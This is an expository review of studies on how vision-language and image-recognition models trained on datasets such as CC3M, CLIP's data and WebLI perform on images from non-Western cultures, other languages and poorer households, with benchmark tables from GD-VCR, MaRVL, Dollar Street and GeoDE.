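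Comparisons across more datasets suggest that size matters less than how the data were chosen. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested whether 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets place some groups closer to pleasant words or pictures than others. The choice of dataset predicted the results best, and the model's design hardly mattered. Models trained on datasets filtered to improve accuracy tended to show more bias. The tests also check whether models associate flowers with pleasantness more than insects, so a higher overall score can partly mean that a model has learned ordinary associations better. Ghate and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of nine models that found less gender bias with larger datasets.

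Adding languages doesn't reliably reduce bias either. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) audited four multilingual CLIP models in ten languages, and their results contradicted the expectation that more languages would reduce bias.

Size alone might not help, because a corpus five times as large, collected in the same way, has about five times as many sailors of each sex, so the ratio of men to women stays the same. The larger corpus also gives the model more examples of faint patterns that it might not learn from a smaller one. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found evidence of this in the snap judgements people make about faces, such as whether someone looks trustworthy. The larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely its pattern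 of judgements resembled the human one.

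## How models trained on CC3M handle images from other cultures

A model trained on CC3M might perform worse on photographs from Kenya or China than on those from the United States. The best direct evidence comes from two studies published in 2021. The models in these studies are tiny by current standards, but we know what data they were trained on.

Both studies use models that are first pre-trained on a large number of image-caption pairs, then fine-tuned on labelled examples of one task. Either stage can cause a low score on pictures from outside the West.

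### Film scenes from four regions

*Broaden the Vision* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced GD-VCR, a test with 328 images, mainly from films and television series, and 886 multiple-choice questions. People who knew each region's culture wrote the questions in English. One question about a South Asian scene is why one person is so happy. The answer is that two other people are getting married, which a model has to infer from the wedding dress and the faces of the people celebrating.

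The study compares ViLBERT, pre-trained on CC3M, with VisualBERT, pre-trained on COCO. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned both on VCR, an older set of similar questions about scenes from films made mostly in Western countries.

| Region | Questions | ViLBERT (CC3M) | VisualBERT (COCO) | People in the US and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 275 | 67.3% | 64.4% | 91.2% |
| South Asia | 221 | 63.6% | 54.9% | 93.0% |
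| Africa | 108 | 59.7% | 47.5% | 87.9% |
| East Asia | 282 | 50.2% | 45.5% | 83.1% |

Random guessing would score 25%. ViLBERT scored 17 points lower on East Asian images than on Western ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Its gaps for South Asia and Africa are much less certain. The African score comes from 108 questions about 40 images, mostly from East Africa, so a gap of 7.5 points could be due to chance.

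This ranking doesn't match differences in internet access, since both models did worst on images from East Asia but Africa has by far the smallest share of people online. CC3M's English-only rule shut out captions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, but that can't explain VisualBERT's weakness on East Asia, because VisualBERT wasn't trained on CC3M.

ViLBERT, which was trained on CC3M, scored 12 points higher than the COCO-trained VisualBERT on African images and 3 points higher on Western ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that CC3M's 3.3 million images cover more of the world than COCO's 80,000. If so, CC3M helped here despite its gaps. But ViLBERT also has a different design and nearly twice as many parameters, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the data.

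### Harder pictures or harder questions?

The East Asian questions may be inherently harder. People in the United States and Britain also did worst on them, scoring 8 points lower than on the Western questions, though they answered only 40 questions per region. ViLBERT's gap was twice as large. Differences in wording seem to explain little of the gap, because a model given the questions and answers without the pictures scored between 33% and 37% in every region.

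Yin and colleagues also wrote 86 simpler questions, such as what someone is wearing, and gave them to VisualBERT. On African images, it answered 56% of the simple questions correctly and 40% of the harder ones. On Western images, it got about 65% of both. They conclude that the model recognises basic things fairly well everywhere but lacks the knowledge to interpret them. That may be right, but only 22 of the simple questions were about African images, so each answer changes the score on those by 4.5 points. They didn't run this check on ViLBERT.

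The results by subject fit the idea that models do worse on scenes that look unfamiliar. VisualBERT did equally well on Western and non-Western parties, but its accuracy was 12 points lower on non-Western weddings than on Western ones, and 22 points lower on non-Western scenes with customers. Yin and colleagues point out that customers in the Asian images often buy from street merchants, while those in the Western images are typically in supermarkets and restaurants.

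Fine-tuning could have caused much of this gap. The Western test images come from the same YouTube channel as the images in VCR's development set, so both models had been fine-tuned on very similar scenes. The study didn't test how much of the gap remains when models pre-trained on CC3M are fine-tuned on films from all four regions.

### Photographs chosen by native speakers

Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, let native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish choose the content of their test. Five speakers of each language listed common things in areas such as food, clothing and sport, and the team kept those that at least two people named. Other native speakers collected photographs from the web and wrote sentences about them. The test gives a model two photographs and a sentence about them, and the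 model must classify the sentence as true or false.

The finished test, MaRVL, has 5,670 items and 4,914 photographs. To answer one Mandarin item correctly, the model must recognize that at least one of two pictures shows a *yuanyang guo*, a hotpot with a divider between two broths.

All seven models in the study learned from the same 2.77 million CC3M pairs, following a setup from *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020). Two of them, mUNITER and xUNITER, also learned from Wikipedia text in 104 languages, so they can process the original sentences. The five English-only models used machine translations into English. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned every model on NLVR2, an English dataset for the same task.

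CC3M only taught these models to connect regions of an image with words. A separate detector, trained on the Visual Genome dataset, recognises the objects. It picks out 36 regions in each image and turns them into numbers, and it stays fixed during pre-training. If the detector represents a divided hotpot much like any other bowl, extra captions may not help.

| Language | xUNITER, original sentences | xUNITER, machine translation | ViLBERT, machine translation | Native speakers |
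|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (NLVR2) | 72.8% | | 72.2% | |
| Turkish | 58.0% | 69.8% | 70.4% | 97.0% |
| Swahili | 55.5% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 93.0% |
| Mandarin | 55.0% | 63.3% | 58.4% | 95.5% |
| Indonesian | 57.1% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 96.3% |
| Tamil | 55.1% | 62.4% | 64.3% | 98.0% |

### How much of the gap is language?

xUNITER averaged 56.1% on MaRVL's original sentences, only slightly above the 50% expected from random guessing. Machine translation into English raised its average to 64.4%, closing about half the gap to its score on the English test. *IGLUE* (Bugliarello, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared models on a wider set of tasks in 20 languages and also found that translating the test into English worked better than relying on a multilingual model.

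Poor translation explains little of the remaining gap. When Liu and colleagues had the Mandarin sentences translated by hand, xUNITER gained only one more point. Even a correct translation can mislead. The English version of the hotpot sentence mentions a "mandarin duck pot", the literal meaning of the Chinese name, though the dish needn't contain duck.

Liu and colleagues also translated part of the English test into Mandarin and kept the same pictures. xUNITER's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 57.1%, so changing the language alone brought it close to chance. This drop and the drop from unfamiliar pictures can't simply be added together, because once a model is close to chance, its accuracy can't fall much further.

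In *Multilingual Multimodal Learning with Machine Translated Text*, Qiu, Oneață and colleagues (2022) instead translated the fine-tuning data for two tests, MaRVL and xGQA. xGQA uses translated questions about the same pictures as its English version.

| Test | Fine-tuning data | English | Average of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRVL | English only | 71.6% | 54.6% |
| MaRVL | Machine-translated | 67.9% | 61.0% |
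| xGQA | English only | 54.8% | 21.7% |
| xGQA | Machine-translated | 48.1% | 45.3% |

Translation nearly closed the gap between English and the other languages on xGQA, but a gap of 7 points remained on MaRVL, where the pictures change along with the language. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results support Liu and colleagues' view that unfamiliar content causes many of the errors.

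That still doesn't identify CC3M as the source. NLVR2's images came from Google searches for ImageNet categories, according to *What Is Missing in Multilingual Visual Reasoning and How to Fix It* (2024), and many show different breeds of dog. The models therefore learned the task from pictures quite unlike those in MaRVL. The MaRVL sentences may also be harder than the English ones, since different people wrote them about different pictures.

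When the sentences are translated into English, scores on the Turkish set come within three points of those on the English test, and scores on the Swahili set are slightly higher than on the Mandarin set. Here too, the scores don't follow internet access. But MaRVL can't show how models handle scenes that nobody has put online, because its photographs all came from the web. Liu and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than eight suitable, openly licensed photographs, which removed 10 of the 88 Swahili concepts and none of the 94 Mandarin ones.

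### The same photographs in 35 languages

Translating CC3M's captions is a cheap way to train models in more languages. UC2 used captions in five languages besides English, and *mBLIP* (2023) lists later models that reused them. In *Crossmodal-3600* (2022), Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues machine-translated the captions into 34 languages, leaving out Cusco Quechua because Google's translation service didn't support it. Their dataset, CC3M-35L, has about 116 million captions but still only 3.3 million photographs.

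With translated captions, a model can learn that *jiko* is a Swahili word for a kitchen, but it learns what a *jiko* looks like from images of kitchens on English-language websites. Translation also can't restore the place names that Google's software deleted.

The translations can also be bad. Qiu and colleagues translated 2.77 million CC3M captions into 19 languages and removed translations that repeated words or copied the English. One Swahili translation of a caption about a floral pattern repeated the words "Mifano ya". Only 54.6% of the Tamil translations passed this check.

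Thapliyal and colleagues tested captioning models on 3,600 photographs chosen to cover the regions where 36 languages are spoken. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption resembles those written by people.

| Caption language | Trained on translated COCO | Pre-trained on CC3M-35L, then translated COCO |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.297 | 0.584 |
| Spanish | 0.194 | 0.425 |
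| Hindi | 0.098 | 0.197 |
| Chinese | 0.087 | 0.202 |

Pre-training on CC3M-35L roughly doubled the scores, compared with a gain of about 14% on COCO's own images. English scores improved about as much as Hindi scores, although the English captions needed no translation. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from CC3M's pictures and wording, which seem more varied than COCO's, though CC3M may itself be a narrow sample of the world.

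Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) later used CC3M-35L to train PaLI, a large Google model. They combined it with about a billion other web images with text in more than 100 languages, so we can learn little about the translated captions from PaLI's results.

Rewriting captions with a model could add more than translating them does. If the rewriting model was trained on broader data, it might recognise henna patterns in a photograph whose CC3M caption mentions only a bride's hands. It might also call ugali mashed potato, and a model trained on the new captions would learn the mistake. Rewriting captions also doesn't add new scenes. *Scaling Laws for Conditional Emergence of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) uses a dataset with 32 million English and German captions, at different levels of detail, for 10 million CC12M images, but the dataset contains no photographs from outside CC12M.

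### Training on Wikipedia instead

In *GIVL*, published two years after GD-VCR, Yin, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to build a model that works better across regions. Instead of web alt text, they used 2.95 million Wikipedia images with the article sections around them, and added 220,000 images from standard datasets.

They also added two training exercises. In one, the model receives a picture and a passage of text and predicts whether they match. Some of the wrong passages describe something similar, such as Jewish paper cuttings for a picture of Chinese ones. In the other, the program replaces an object with a lookalike from an unrelated category, such as a red frisbee for a round red paper cutting, and the model must detect the swap.

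The GIVL team also retrained an existing model, VinVL, on GIVL's data, so comparing the two models helps separate the effect of the data from that of the exercises. The table shows accuracy on GD-VCR. For VinVL and GIVL, the Western scores are calculated from the published non-Western scores and gaps.

| Model | Training images | Western | Non-Western | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 3.3 million (CC3M) | 67.3% | 56.7% | 10.6 points |
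| VinVL, original | 5.65 million | 77.8% | 66.8% | 11.0 points |
| VinVL, GIVL's data | 3.17 million | 74.9% | 66.5% | 8.5 points |
| GIVL | 3.17 million | 74.6% | 68.4% | 6.1 points |
| GIVL, trained longer | 3.17 million | 75.4% | 70.4% | 5.0 points |

The GIVL paper lists ViLBERT's gap as 7.3 points, but that figure compares the Western images with the whole test, which includes them.

Changing VinVL's training data narrowed the gap between its accuracy on Western and non-Western images by lowering its Western accuracy, while its non-Western accuracy hardly changed. This isn't quite a fair test of the Wikipedia data, because the retrained VinVL used fewer images and a quarter as many training steps as the original. Adding the new training tasks then raised non-Western accuracy by 2 points. That is about 12 of 611 questions, so the gain could be chance, though longer training added 2 more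 points.

GIVL and the original VinVL both scored 72.5% on an English translation of MaRVL. GIVL had the smaller gap between MaRVL and NLVR2 only because it did worse on NLVR2, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model understands pictures from outside the West any better. Matching VinVL with much less data is still a good result.

*GD-COMET* (2023) instead supplied the missing knowledge as text. A language model trained on facts about different cultures generates statements about a scene, and the image model uses them to choose an answer. This method outperformed several baselines on GD-VCR.

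### Cultural tests of current models

Newer models use CC3M little or not at all. *PALO* (2024), a chat model for ten languages, uses it only to connect its image network to its language model, as LLaVA does. Recent cultural tests are therefore weak evidence about CC3M, but they show whether training on far more data has solved the problem.

Language by itself now seems to be a minor obstacle for the best models. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested, in 25 languages, how well models judge answers to questions about images. OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. However, the test didn't measure cultural knowledge.

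Questions that require knowledge of a particular culture remain harder for models. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) tested 16 models with handwritten questions about Polish culture and language. The best, Qwen3.5-397B, answered 71.45% correctly, and the language of the prompt affected the scores. Most people in Poland are online, so a lack of internet access is unlikely to explain the errors. Without equally difficult questions about, say, American culture, it's impossible to tell from the score how much worse the models do on Polish culture.

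*Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) presents about 32,200 captions and questions on Bengali culture in four languages and five Bengali dialects. If a model did well in standard Bengali but badly in a dialect, the problem would be language rather than a lack of suitable training images.

*NormViz* (2026) tests 21 models on 16 countries. To check what the models could see, the researchers added written descriptions of the images. Molmo 2 8B's score rose from 5.0% to 30.1%, and a small InternVL model's score rose from 13.4% to 19.8%. Molmo evidently had enough knowledge to answer many more questions than it could from the pictures alone. Such a model might gain little from more text about other cultures, but more pictures with accurate descriptions could help.

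## Recognising objects in poorer homes

MaRVL and GD-VCR can't show how models handle the belongings of people who have put nothing online, but a dataset called Dollar Street comes much closer. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, sent photographers into homes around the world to record the same everyday things in each, such as stoves, toothbrushes and beds. The occupants didn't need a camera or a website, and some of the homes had no internet access.

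In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues (2022) turned the photographs into a machine-learning dataset of 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries. The photographers worked from a list of up to 289 topics and spent up to a day in each home, often with a local helper who asked about the family's income. Families signed a consent form and received no money, though the photographer could give them a small present, such as a family portrait.

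Gapminder measured income as the value of what each adult consumes in a month, adjusted for local prices. This includes food that a family grows itself. The homes' incomes range from $26.99 to $19,671 a month, with a median of $685.

Dollar Street isn't a random sample of the world's homes. India has 4,704 images, while Canada has 45, all from one household. The dataset is therefore much better for comparing richer and poorer homes than for judging any single country.

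### Soap mistaken for turmeric

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used an earlier version of Dollar Street with 20,455 images from 264 homes. It tested commercial recognition services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Clarifai, along with a model trained on public data. Human annotators checked whether any of a system's top five guesses matched the photograph's label.

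Accuracy was about 10% lower in homes with a monthly income below $50 than in those above $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. For soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, the labels from IBM's system included "turmeric" and "seasoning". For soap in a British home with $1,890 a month, they included "soap dispenser", but also "gas tank".

Accuracy was also 15 to 20 points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso. The result for Somalia is uncertain because even the larger 2022 release has only 52 images from there. All these systems predate CLIP.

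### CLIP in the poorest homes

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, tested CLIP on Dollar Street after removing subjective topics such as "most loved item". They measured the similarity between each photograph and a sentence naming its topic, such as "This is a photo of a toilet". LAION and DataComp used the same kind of score to filter image-text pairs from the web. The table gives the average similarity for each quarter of the images, from the poorest homes to the richest.

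| Monthly income | OpenAI's CLIP, smaller | OpenAI's CLIP, larger | CLIP trained on LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| $195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

Each model has its own scale, so only differences within a column are meaningful. In all three columns, scores rise with income up to about $700 a month and then level off.

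Even differences this small can affect which images a filter keeps. DataComp's threshold with a large version of CLIP was 0.243, and photographs from the poorest homes averaged only slightly more, at 0.259. A filter like that would probably discard a larger share of them than of photographs from rich homes. Web captions vary more than these test sentences, though, so we can't use the scores to estimate how much larger.

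Nwatu and colleagues also used CLIP as a search engine. For each topic, they ranked the whole dataset by similarity to the topic's name. If the topic had 300 photographs, they counted how many of those appeared in the top 300. CLIP missed 86.5% of the images from the poorest quarter. The table shows the share it found for four topics.

| Topic | Poorest quarter | Second | Third | Richest quarter |
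|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet paper | 7.3% | 36.7% | 69.9% | 86.5% |
| Toothbrush | 17.0% | 37.3% | 65.5% | 64.4% |
| Light sources | 10.2% | 19.0% | 35.6% | 32.7% |
| Getting water | 2.0% | 8.3% | 21.9% | 13.7% |

The search did badly on light sources even in rich homes, partly because Dollar Street has separate topics for lights in the kitchen, in the living room and by the bed. A kitchen lamp that ranks high for "light sources" can therefore count as a mistake.

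A search is also a hard test, because every photograph competes with tens of thousands of others. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, by Gustafson, Richards and colleagues at Meta (2023), reports an easier test, in which CLIP chose from a list of categories and was marked correct if any of its top five choices was right. Its accuracy was still 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones.

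### When a clay pot is a refrigerator

In Dollar Street, the topic "refrigerator" includes electric refrigerators, cooler boxes and clay pots, because the tags describe what a thing is for. If family members clean their teeth with their fingers, a photograph of a hand can be tagged "toothbrush".

CLIP learned the word "refrigerator" from web captions, where it mostly refers to a tall appliance with a door. People who post pictures of clay pots usually call them clay pots, so CLIP learns to match the pictures with those words instead. A search for refrigerators using CLIP could therefore miss a clay pot used to keep food cool, even if the training data included thousands of pictures of clay pots.

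CLIP may therefore miss an object because its training data included nothing like it, or because it recognises the object but doesn't connect it with the label. More photographs from poor homes would help in the first case. In the second, the captions would also have to mention what the object is used for. It's debatable whether the second kind of miss is an error, since some of the toilet paper in Dollar Street is leaves, grass or newspaper, and few people would call a leaf "toilet paper".

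People often reject these labels too. Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disagreed with the label on 18.1% of the images they examined. A larger group from several countries then rejudged the disputed images and rejected the label in 88.4% of judgements on toilet paper and 83.5% on refrigerators. Annotators from the region where the photograph was taken disagreed slightly more often than outsiders (49.1% against 46.8%), so unfamiliarity with local customs doesn't explain the disputes. If the disputed labels are concentrated in poor homes, some of the income gap comes from the labels, but the published figures don't show whether they are.

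Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, tried changing the wording of the search. They first used AI models to name the object in each photograph, and found that the object didn't match the photograph's topic name in 38.25% of cases, averaged across topics. For example, a photograph from Malawi under the topic "toothpaste" showed charcoal. They then repeated the search with descriptions of what an object does, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", which fits a straw mat as well as a bed.

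The gap between the richer and poorer halves of the dataset shrank by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 points for SigLIP 2, a newer model. But CLIP found fewer of the right images overall, so it must have lost accuracy on the richer homes. When asked for an object that cleans dishes, it returned dishes and cutlery. A sentence with both the name and the function, such as "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. It clearly improved the results for poorer homes and only slightly worsened them for richer ones.

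The best evidence that models can already tell many of these objects apart comes from *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, by Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023). They took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which assigns the categories, on part of Dollar Street. On the rest, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa fell from 17.1 percentage points to 5.5.

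The other layers hadn't changed, so they must already have encoded most of what the model needed to tell the objects apart. The model mainly lacked the link between an unfamiliar-looking stove and the category "stove". If photographs from the same home were in both the training and test sets, the test was too easy. But the gap also fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 on GeoDE, which the retraining hadn't used.

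### Poor photographs or dark rooms?

Low resolution doesn't explain the gap. The African photographs average 11.5 megapixels and the European ones 11.1, and recognition models usually shrink a picture to a few hundred pixels on each side anyway. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between resolution and accuracy.

Lighting is a more plausible cause. The same team had annotators compare about 14,000 photographs with three typical pictures of the same category and mark which of 16 features, such as colour, pose and texture, were different. In low-income homes, CLIP's mistakes were most strongly associated with unusual texture, partly hidden objects and darkness. Annotators marked texture as different in 10.2% of the low-income images and 2.0% of the high-income ones.

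A home without electric light looks dark even in a well-taken photograph. But a model might fail to recognise objects in a dark room even if its training data had many examples of those objects. The method also creates some of the association, because the "typical" pictures were mostly the ones that another recognition model had classified correctly with the most confidence. Pictures that differed from them were therefore likely to be hard for models in general.

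To test whether texture causes errors, Gustafson and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income images with unusual texture, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%. The gain is encouraging, but some of it could be luck because the test probably covered only a few hundred such images.

They also checked whether models do worse on categories with fewer training images, and found only weak correlations. We can't learn much about poor homes from this, because they counted all types of stove together. A training set with a million images of gas stoves and none of charcoal stoves would still have a high count for stoves.

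### English category names

DeVries and colleagues suspected that English was part of the problem, because the makers of most recognition datasets searched for pictures matching a list of English words. Some household items have no English name. Even when a translation exists, searching for it can return different pictures, as the team showed by searching Flickr for "wedding" and "spices" in English and in Hindi. They presented these searches as examples and didn't measure how much of the accuracy gap language causes.

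The gap also appears in models that don't learn from captions, so English captions can't be the whole explanation. One example is DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025 and trained on images alone. Someone still has to match its output to named categories, and that step uses English.

### Has the gap shrunk?

Richards and colleagues compared 98 models, from older designs to CLIP models trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs. For every extra point of accuracy on ImageNet, the models gained about 1.4 points on three harder tests of the same kind, which include sketches and unusual viewpoints, but only about half a point on Dollar Street.

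Accuracy on Dollar Street improved almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, so the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. GeoDE showed no clear trend. Neither larger models nor more training data reliably reduced the gap, though the estimates were too uncertain to show that either widened it.

Weak models often have small gaps because they do badly everywhere, so the tripling is less alarming than it sounds. A model that is right 10% of the time in Africa and 15% in Europe has a gap of only 5 points. As models improve, the gap can widen until accuracy in rich homes approaches 100%, after which it has to shrink.

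The newest available breakdown by income seems to be in *DINOv3* (2025), and it fits that account. The paper reports the accuracy of three successive vision models on homes from different income groups and regions.

| Model | Low income | Medium income | High income | Africa | Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 (2022) | 59.7% | 78.5% | 86.6% | 65.9% | 76.3% | 81.1% | 85.6% |
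| DINOv2 (2023) | 67.4% | 83.3% | 90.5% | 74.0% | 81.6% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 69.6% | 85.7% | 90.9% | 76.7% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The gap between high- and low-income homes fell from 26.9 points to 21.3, and the gap between Europe and Africa from 19.7 to 14.0. Most of that progress came between the first two models.

Error rates are less encouraging. SEERv2 was wrong on 40.3% of images from low-income homes and 13.4% of those from high-income homes, a ratio of 3.0. For DINOv3, the rates were 30.4% and 9.1%, a ratio of 3.3. General progress has reduced errors on images from poorer homes, but it hasn't narrowed the relative gap.

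Work from 2026 adds little on this question. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) predicted very accurately how 27 models would rank on 1,600 Dollar Street images, using only ImageNet images. A developer can use a good ranking to choose the model likely to do best overall, but that model could still do much worse in poor homes. There seem to be no published results by household income for the leading chat models of 2026, which may well do better than DINOv3.

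### Income or region?

For all three models in the table, the income gap is larger than the regional one. But Dollar Street's poor homes are mostly in Africa and its rich ones mostly elsewhere, so the two gaps overlap. Gustafson and colleagues give the number of images for each combination of region and income level.

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
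| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |

These counts allow a rough calculation. Suppose only income mattered, so that DINOv3 was equally accurate on low-income homes everywhere, and likewise for the other two groups. Its accuracy for Africa would then be

$$\frac{2{,}141 \times 69.6 + 1{,}443 \times 85.7 + 280 \times 90.9}{3{,}864} = 77.2\%$$

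The same calculation gives 88.3% for Europe. Income differences alone would therefore produce a gap of 11.1 points, about four-fifths of the actual gap of 14.0 points.

If only region mattered, DINOv3 would score 79.9% on low-income homes and 86.5% on high-income ones. That gap of less than 7 points is only about a third of the actual gap, which is 21.3 points. Income, by contrast, accounts for most of the difference between regions. The calculation assumes that DINOv3 was tested on the same mix of images, which seems right because the income and regional figures both imply an overall accuracy of about 84%.

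Two other results support this. DeVries and colleagues looked at 2,221 photographs from India alone and found that accuracy still rose with household income. Richards and colleagues found much smaller regional gaps on GeoDE than on Dollar Street (an average of 5.0 points against 14.5 for one older family of models). GeoDE's pictures came from crowd workers, who probably include few people from the very poorest homes. But GeoDE also has fewer categories, which may be easier.

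Many of the poorest homes in Dollar Street probably weren't online, but the dataset doesn't record which homes had internet access. It records only their country and income among these factors, so researchers can't use it to compare connected and unconnected homes with the same income. A family that buys a cheap phone and a data plan still has the same clay pot and dark kitchen, so a model will probably recognise the objects in their home no better than before unless people like them also post pictures that end up in a training set.

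## What models lose when trained only on English captions

Several teams have tested how the language of captions affects models. They train models of the same design on English captions and on captions in any language from across the web, then compare the results. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for internet access, which would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without photographs posted by newly connected families.

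### Three versions of one dataset

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained SigLIP models, Google's variant of CLIP, on three versions of WebLI, a private Google collection of web images and captions. The first had only pairs with English captions, and the second had pairs in every language. The third had the same images as the second, with all the captions translated into English by Google's software. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and they trained three models on each version to see how much the scores varied by chance.

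| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the object | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the right caption | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL, naming the concept | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Landmarks, naming the place | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
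| Dollar Street, guessing the country | 17.5% | 21.5% | 20.4% |
| GeoDE, guessing the country | 16.4% | 26.3% | 26.2% |

The English-only models scored higher on ImageNet and COCO and lower on everything else. The differences between the first and last columns are all statistically significant. English-only training lowered scores by more than 5 points on landmarks but by only 1.4 on the household objects in Dollar Street. An English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for Canada's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral for the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal.

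Training on captions in their original languages raised the Dollar Street score by only 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. These tests use English category names, and a model trained on many languages is trained on less English text. Translating the captions into English avoids this problem.

The last two rows of the table show how well each model can identify the country where a photograph was taken, a test that doesn't use category names. A simple classifier was trained on the output of each model's image half, using up to ten photographs per country. The two worldwide versions did about equally well, and on GeoDE both beat the English-only version by 10 points. Since the captions' language made little difference, the advantage must come mostly from the additional image-caption pairs, particularly their images. But identifying a photograph's country is a different skill from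 recognising the objects in it, and the gains in naming objects are much smaller.

### The effect on poorer homes

The English-only models correctly identified 29.9% of the Dollar Street photographs from homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from homes with more than $1,998. The 32.5-point gap fell to 27.4 points when models were trained on translated captions from around the world. The English-only rule therefore accounted for about a sixth of the income gap in this experiment.

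Even that estimate is rough, because Pouget and colleagues don't report a margin of error for the gaps. In a later Google experiment, nine models trained on multilingual data had gaps between 29.0 and 33.0 points, so a change of 5 points is probably real but could easily be a few points off. Either way, most of the gap remained after the language filter was removed.

The gains were also uneven across regions. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose for Africa and South America and fell for North America and Europe. On MaRVL, the models improved on the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin sets and did about as well as before on the Swahili and Tamil sets.

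### Why standard tests hide the loss

A developer who tested these models only on ImageNet and COCO would choose the English-only version, since it scores 2 points higher on ImageNet and 5 points higher on COCO. ImageNet's pictures are disproportionately American, so a model that has never seen an Iranian tower loses little on that test. Pouget and colleagues compared more than 40 models and found that improving scores on culturally diverse tests generally meant losing accuracy on Western-oriented ones.

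A test can miss the problem even if its photographs come from many countries. Crossmodal-3600 covers the regions of 36 languages, but when the team tested models on matching its photographs with English captions, there was no significant difference between the three versions. After looking at the photographs, the team concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the ones from outside the West. Of the 100 photographs from the Arab world, 12 showed cars. English-only training data already includes many pictures of cars and many tourists' photographs.

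### Translating 128 million captions

*Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* tests the same idea on public data, with a quality filter. The researchers took 128 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool and translated every caption into English with NLLB, an open model that covers 200 languages. They then used a filtering model to score how well each caption matched its image. That model's makers had trained it on three datasets, including CC3M and CC12M, so Google's early choices still influenced which pairs passed the filter.

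The team trained a small CLIP model on each of several selections, for the same number of steps. The GeoDE column shows each model's accuracy in the region where its accuracy was lowest.

| Training pairs | Number | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions only | 16.0 million | 28.3% | 66.6% | 32.7% |
| All languages, original captions | 25.6 million | 31.6% | 68.8% | 35.0% |
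| The same pairs, translated after filtering | 25.6 million | 30.4% | 66.8% | 33.1% |
| All languages, translated before filtering | 25.6 million | 32.9% | 70.9% | 35.9% |
| Second and fourth selections combined | 51.2 million | 33.6% | 72.5% | 36.1% |

The third row helps separate the effect of the images from that of the language. It uses the same images as the second row, but with translated captions, and the model did worse on every measure. The team suspects translation errors, because web captions are often strings of short, ungrammatical phrases, sometimes in more than one language.

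Translating captions helped only when it was done before filtering. When the filter used the original captions, most of the pairs it selected were English, though English pairs made up about a third of the pool. Most of the selection came from other languages once the filter used translated captions, and about a third of the images changed. Translation therefore helped mainly by getting different pairs through the filter, with new images and new subjects in the captions.

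The team also tested whether images and captions differ between English and other languages. Its classifier for separating images with English captions from the rest was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Perfect accuracy was impossible because many images appear on both English and foreign-language pages. The team compared captions using a similarity score that approaches 1 when two sets of text are alike. Two samples of English captions scored 0.96, while English captions and captions from other languages scored 0.62, even though both had gone through the translation model.

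On GeoDE, translating captions before filtering raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 points for Africa, the largest gain of any region. The African gain surprised the team because few of the pairs had captions in African languages. Pairs with French, Portuguese or Arabic captions may have included pictures from Africa, or pictures from Asia and Latin America may have shown similar objects. The results are consistent with both explanations.

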